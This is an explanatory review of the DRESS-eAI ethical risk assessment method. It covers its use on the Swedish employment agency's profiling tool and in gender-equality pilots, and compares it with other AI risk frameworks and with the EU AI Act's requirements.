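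| | First case study | Arbetsförmedlingen's tool from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Deep learning with 64 features | Neural network with 26 variables, plus data on the postal area |
| Prediction | Distance from the labour market | Chance of having a job within six months |
| Categories | Three, set by rules | Three, set by thresholds: too near, suitable, too far |
| Caseworker's power | Can change the category, but only depending on the outcome (preprint) | Must contact a special working group to overrule a "no" |

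The similarity in the last row is the most telling, because other profiling tools also use three categories. Berman mentions a Polish one that scored 24 questions and sorted people into three profiles. One difference is that the case study has 64 features. This could be because developers often split one variable, such as occupation, into several features, but the authors may also be describing another version or another tool. Another difference is that the case study uses language proficiency as an input, which is missing from the list of data in Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*. The identification is plausible but remains an inference.

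Berman analysed the letters in which the agency explained its decisions. In each letter, the agency listed four factors that had contributed to the assessment, such as age or city of residence, but didn't explain how each had affected it. Time unemployed always came first. The agency ranked the other factors with LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate a complex one around a single prediction and can give inconsistent results.

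The explanation could even cite a factor that had counted against the decision. Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding a job. The tool classes this person as too near the labour market to need the programme. If age had considerably lowered the estimated chance, it would have counted against that decision, but the letter would still list it among the reasons. The letters also did not mention that the agency adjusted its thresholds partly to control how many people joined the programme, so a person could be refused because the threshold had moved and never learn this.

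Arbetsförmedlingen tells job seekers that an employment officer makes the decision, but Berman found that the agency instructed caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases. Some were reluctant to ask the working group for an exception because it rarely granted one. De Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, also criticised the opacity of the neural network and found that managers did not fully understand how it worked. They reported that pressure for efficiency often took priority over ethical concerns and stakeholder involvement, and recommended giving job seekers a part in decision-making.

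If this was the system in the first case study, serious problems remained in the caseworker's use of the output and in the explanations, both of which the project team had worked on. The risk scan might miss misleading explanations, because an organisation using LIME has a method for explaining its model. But nobody has published a comparable study of the tool as it was before the assessment, so it may still have improved.

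At least some of the opacity was also avoidable. Berman cites the agency's experiments, in which the neural network was 68% accurate, a simple linear model 66%, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models 74%. In 2023 the agency replaced the network with a model that estimates a person's chance of finding work without the effect of employment programmes. In *SPES's Job Seeker Profiling*, a presentation by an analyst at the agency, Helgesson (2024) puts the new model's accuracy at 76%. Accuracy here means the share of people the model places on the correct side of a threshold, and it can make a model look better than it is. By Helgesson's figures, 71% of the people in the test didn't find a job, so a rule that placed everyone far from the labour market would have been right 71% of the time.

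Helgesson also describes a check that is directly relevant to the concern about foreign-born women. A model is well calibrated for a group if its average prediction matches what happens. For example, if it gives a group of women a 30% chance of finding work, about 30% of them should find it. The agency can compare predictions with outcomes by sex and country of birth. Felländer and colleagues could have reported this comparison from before and after their assessment, which would have been far more informative than the number of risk scenarios. But if employers discriminate against foreign-born women, even a well-calibrated model will correctly predict that fewer of them will find jobs, and the agency may then exclude some of them from the programme as too far from the labour market.

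### Two more trials, on gender equality

The Swedish Gender Equality Agency (Jämställdhetsmyndigheten) later used the method with anch.AI in a pilot project funded by Vinnova. Their guide, *AI och jämställdhet i statlig förvaltning* ("AI and gender equality in state administration"), calls it the Framework for Sustainable AI and cites the DRESS-eAI preprint as its source. The framework has the same four pitfalls and four fundamentals. The project team added questions on three further risks: that AI creates inequality between women and men, reproduces existing inequality, or discriminates against individuals because of their sex.

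The guide has five steps instead of six, because stakeholder engagement no longer has its own phase. In the part on the final report, Jämställdhetsmyndigheten and anch.AI note that there may be reason to consult the people affected. They say it is important to involve outsiders and end users, but an agency could follow all five steps without speaking to any of them.

One trial was at the Swedish Tax Agency, on a different system from the fraud detector. People can write comments in a free-text field on their income tax returns, and the system sorts these into about 50 subjects so that each return reaches the right official. The team's main concern was that women and men might write differently, which could make the system less accurate for one sex. The chosen subjects might also suit one sex's comments better. The Tax Agency was considering automatically sorting some comments into a "no action"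 class, which would make these problems more serious because an official might never read a misclassified comment. The team proposed better selection and analysis of training data, evaluating the results separately for women and men, staff training and a permanent group of experts from different fields.

The other trial, at Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, assessed a platform that several departments use to build and run machine-learning models. One use is to identify disabilities and limits on people's activities. The team found that staff might check only what discrimination and data-protection law required, leave out colleagues with expertise in gender equality, and choose unsuitable data as a result. It recommended written instructions on selecting training data, testing for gender bias and evaluating systems after launch. The method is meant to assess one system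 for one purpose, so it didn't suit the platform well and the findings were general.

These trials show that other people can adapt the questionnaire to a new subject, but they are weaker evidence that it finds real problems. Jämställdhetsmyndigheten and anch.AI state that they identified only risks that could arise in theory, and that the main purpose was learning. The Tax Agency could have tested the first concern by having officials classify a sample of comments by hand and comparing the system's error rates for women and men, but the guide reports no such test.

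## How the method compares with others and how it has been received

The two case studies had no comparison group, so they can't show whether DRESS-eAI works better than another method. Felländer and colleagues compare it with two earlier works, a design standard and a survey of risk assessment methods, but only by describing them.

The standard is IEEE 7000-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. An organisation that follows it asks selected stakeholders which ethical values matter to them, ranks the values and traces them through the design. The bank from the earlier example would talk to an advice centre for immigrants before its developers built anything. If applicants cared most about being able to understand and contest a refusal, the developers would have to design for that.

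Felländer and colleagues see two advantages in their method: it draws on the organisation's own data, and it is useful even when the system already exists. The second is a real advantage, because many organisations need to examine software that they bought or built years ago. But they don't mention the corresponding weakness, which is that an organisation using DRESS-eAI doesn't hear from stakeholders until phase E, whereas engineers using IEEE 7000 hear from them while the design can still change. An organisation could sensibly use IEEE 7000 during design and DRESS-eAI afterwards.

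The survey, by Ezeani, Koene and colleagues (2021), identified four leading practices: categorising risks, managing them, setting requirements for trustworthy AI, and deciding which stakeholders should help find and reduce risks. Felländer and colleagues write that all four have parallels in DRESS-eAI. That is fair, since the method has eight risks, six phases and four fundamentals, and divides its questions by role. These parallels show that DRESS-eAI resembled good practice in 2021, but not that it improved on it.

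A more useful comparison would have been with the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group published in 2020. It is also a set of questions an organisation uses to examine its own AI. Felländer and colleagues cite it in their introduction as an existing form of self-assessment but leave it out of their comparison.

### Other ways to measure a risk

Vyhmeister and Castane (2024), in *TAI-PRM*, also start from ISO 31000, but they score risks with numbers where DRESS-eAI uses qualitative ratings. Their method is for manufacturing and adapts failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which a team lists the ways something can fail and scores each one. They define 11 families of ethical failure, including harm to the environment, which the eight risks omit. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence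 (O) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = S × O × D

Suppose the bank gives its scenario about recent immigrants an 8 for severity, a 7 for likelihood and, because nobody compares refusal rates, a 9 for difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives 504 out of a possible 1,000. If the bank starts comparing the rates every month, the third score might fall to 3 and the result to 168.

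Detection deserves its own score because a rejected applicant rarely learns that the model was wrong, and an unnoticed error can continue for years. The heat map in DRESS-eAI has no such score. But multiplying the scores can mislead, since in the example the product falls by two thirds although the model still rejects the same people. A catastrophic failure that is unlikely and easy to detect (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) also ranks below a moderate one (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). Two teams can disagree about whether a score should be 7 as easily as about whether a risk is "likely", though with numbers an outsider can at least see where they disagree.

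A Danish tool, AIRA, puts more weight on the system's performance than DRESS-eAI does. Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher (2021), in *Designing a risk assessment tool for artificial intelligence systems*, built it with a government agency already experienced in AI, where they used and evaluated successive versions. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, write that it covers measures such as fairness, interpretability and privacy and structures communication between stakeholders. The bank's two refusal rates would belong in such an assessment, but the DRESS-eAI risk scan doesn't record them. Nagbøl and colleagues worked with a single agency and Felländer and colleagues report only two case studies, so neither team has shown that its tool suits organisations in general.

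In *AI risk assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) designed a method for the EU's AI Act using a model of risk from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to Vyhmeister and Castane, the assessor estimates the size of a risk from the interactions among its determinants, the drivers behind each determinant, and other types of risk. In climate research, for example, the damage from a flood depends on the flood itself (hazard), how many people live in its path (exposure) and how badly it would hurt them (vulnerability).

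In the bank's case, the hazard is a wrongful refusal, exposure depends on how many recent immigrants apply, and vulnerability depends on whether they can borrow elsewhere. If the only other lender in town closed, the risk would grow even though the model had not changed. A group using DRESS-eAI might notice this when it discussed severity, but nothing in the method prompts it to separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The aims also differ, since Novelli and colleagues want the regulatory response to be proportionate to the risk in a particular scenario, whereas Felländer and colleagues want an organisation to find its own weak points and assign someone to fix them.

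### Who takes part and what the public can see

Murashova, Lindblom and colleagues, a Norwegian group, have paid closer attention to how participants interact. They began by combining CORAS, a model-based method for analysing security risks, with the Story Dialog Method, in which participants discuss experiences from practice. They worked with private and public organisations and concluded that ethical risk assessment of AI is feasible. They also treated power relationships as a problem that a method's design has to address.

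Differences in rank matter for DRESS-eAI too. In phase C, a loan officer may not want to contradict the head of credit models, who might decide the officer's next promotion. The questionnaire gives some protection because staff in each role answer their own questions before the workshop. However, Felländer and colleagues don't explain how the assessors should handle differences in rank once everyone meets.

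The Norwegian work led to ENACT. Murashova, Bergsjø and colleagues developed and tested its format, structure, scope and support tools with a consortium of businesses, and describe three of its steps. ENACT is qualitative, so it is closer to the workshops in DRESS-eAI than to the scores in TAI-PRM. As with DRESS-eAI, the evidence concerns whether organisations can carry out the procedure, not how it affects the people assessed.

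Canada's federal government goes much further in publishing results. Since 2019, as Irigoyen and colleagues describe, every federal project that automates a decision about people has had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch. The answers to its 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation place the system on one of four levels. Level I requires basic documentation, while Level IV, for decisions such as parole, requires outside peer review, plain-language explanations, a human who can override the system, and recertification every year. The government publishes the results, and its Treasury Board can suspend projects that ignore the process.

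The Canadian assessment has about half as many questions as the DRESS-eAI risk scan and also relies on what project teams report about themselves. But the consequences of each level are fixed in advance, and outsiders can read and challenge the answers. A DRESS-eAI client decides for itself how much risk to accept and need not publish anything. This privacy probably makes staff more candid, but it also leaves journalists, applicants and courts with nothing to examine. TAI-PRM offers a compromise, because Vyhmeister and Castane use the tool to share the types of failure their manufacturing partners found. Felländer and colleagues could similarly publish anonymous risk scenarios from their database.

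### What researchers have made of it

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 27 citations of the paper by June 2026. Two reviews, for example, describe the method without testing it.

Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, introduced the collection of articles in which *Digital Society* published the paper. Mökander writes that similar frameworks already existed and that the main contribution of Felländer and colleagues is detailed guidance on how to carry out each phase. This is a more modest assessment than the authors' own description of the method as unique to their knowledge, and a more accurate one. (Mökander also calls the sixth phase "AI sustainability reporting", a name that the published paper doesn't use.)

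Felländer et al. (2022) warn against confusing risk assessment with auditing, so it is slightly odd that the paper appeared in a collection on auditing. But Mökander's broad definition of auditing includes checks against an organisation's own values and policies, so the gap analysis comes close to being an audit. It lacks the independence that Mökander also considers necessary.

At the end of the review, Mökander lists five conditions for a feasible and effective audit, without applying them to DRESS-eAI. The audit should be structured and transparent, have a clear scope and a clear standard to judge against, combine technical tests with an examination of the organisation, include continuous monitoring, and be carried out by an independent third party. DRESS-eAI is structured, and each assessment has a clear scope, but it does less well on the rest. The assessors examine the organisation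 but don't test the model, and they repeat a questionnaire rather than monitor continuously. An outside team leads the work, but it also recommends the remedies and reports on whether they helped, so it is partly judging its own advice.

These are conditions for an audit, which Felländer and colleagues never promised. They matter if a client publicly presents a completed assessment as proof that its system is safe.

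Another article in the same collection suggests how to fill the largest of these gaps. Hasan and colleagues (2022) drew on four years of auditing AI for clients and, as Mökander reports, described how broad ethical risk assessment and narrow technical tests for bias depend on each other. Workshop participants can identify which groups the technicians should compare, and the technicians can then test whether the participants' fears are justified.

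Irigoyen and colleagues give DRESS-eAI two sentences in their July 2026 overview. They present it as a step from governance to implementation that combines technical, legal and social insights to deal with ethical risks "practically and sustainably". The only evidence they offer for that claim is Felländer et al. (2022) itself. Elsewhere they write that current approaches often remain theoretical or limited to one domain and lack broad validation in different kinds of organisation. DRESS-eAI is not limited to one domain and has had some practical trials, but it also lacks broad validation.

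The kind of risk management to which DRESS-eAI belongs has also drawn criticism. Sattlegger and Bharosa (2024), in *Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice*, studied Dutch public bodies through a survey and interviews. They argue that risk specialists tend to rely on quantifiable tools such as heat maps while operational staff document compliance, and that this division draws attention away from ethical risks that emerge only as people use a system. They cite the Dutch tax administration, whose algorithm used dual nationality as a sign of risk in applications for childcare benefit and contributed to false accusations of fraud.

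DRESS-eAI avoids part of this problem by bringing specialists and operational staff into the same workshop. But it still uses a heat map, and a group can only place a scenario on the map if someone has thought of it. Felländer and colleagues also hope to make their categories exhaustive, whereas Sattlegger and Bharosa deny that ethical risks form a finite list. If they are right, more use cases will improve the list but not complete it, and the organisation will need to keep listening to complaints after launch.

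Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a detailed criticism of DRESS-eAI. The Swedish pilot on gender equality comes closest to outside use, but anch.AI took part in that too. A replication would not be difficult in principle. Two teams could assess the same system separately and compare their priority scenarios, if anch.AI or its successor gave both the full questionnaire.

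### From risk assessment to legal compliance

After the paper was published, anch.AI merged with Fairly AI, a Canadian company, to form Asenion. In slides from 2024 that still used the anch.AI name, the company cited the paper while offering clients compliance with the AI Act.

Felländer and colleagues had been more cautious in 2022. They wrote that DRESS-eAI does not by itself fully assess compliance with regulations such as the Act, which was then a proposal. But they also called the method a step towards common standards for high-risk AI. They added that an organisation applying the method could directly fulfil the Center's Declaration of Ethical AI, which the Center had issued to help organisations prepare for the Act.

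The offer in the slides doesn't necessarily contradict the paper. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and a company could have added legal checks to its software in the two years after publication. But the paper can only support the risk assessment, so citing it doesn't show that the product includes legal checks, and a client would need separate evidence for them. Such evidence is often hard to obtain. *PASTA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI systems against several policies, describes commercial governance platforms as typically keeping their implementations confidential.

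The method as published does not cover a considerable part of what the Act requires for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit. Irigoyen and colleagues set out these requirements, and the table compares some of them with the method.

| Duty under the Act | What DRESS-eAI provides | What the organisation must add |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and evaluate risks, including foreseeable misuse | The risk scan and risk scenarios, with misuse as one of the pitfalls | A consistent way to judge likelihood and severity |
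| Reduce risks through design, controls, information and user training | A plan of measures with risk owners | Evidence that the measures work |
| Test the system's performance | Questions about whether staff have tested it | The tests |
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | A repeat scan | Regular monitoring of the system in use |
| Pass a conformity assessment before the system reaches the market | Records that may be useful as background | The assessment itself |

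An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The bank could use DRESS-eAI now to find weak points in its lending model and appoint people to deal with them. It would still need to measure the model's errors and have a lawyer check the documentation before December 2027.
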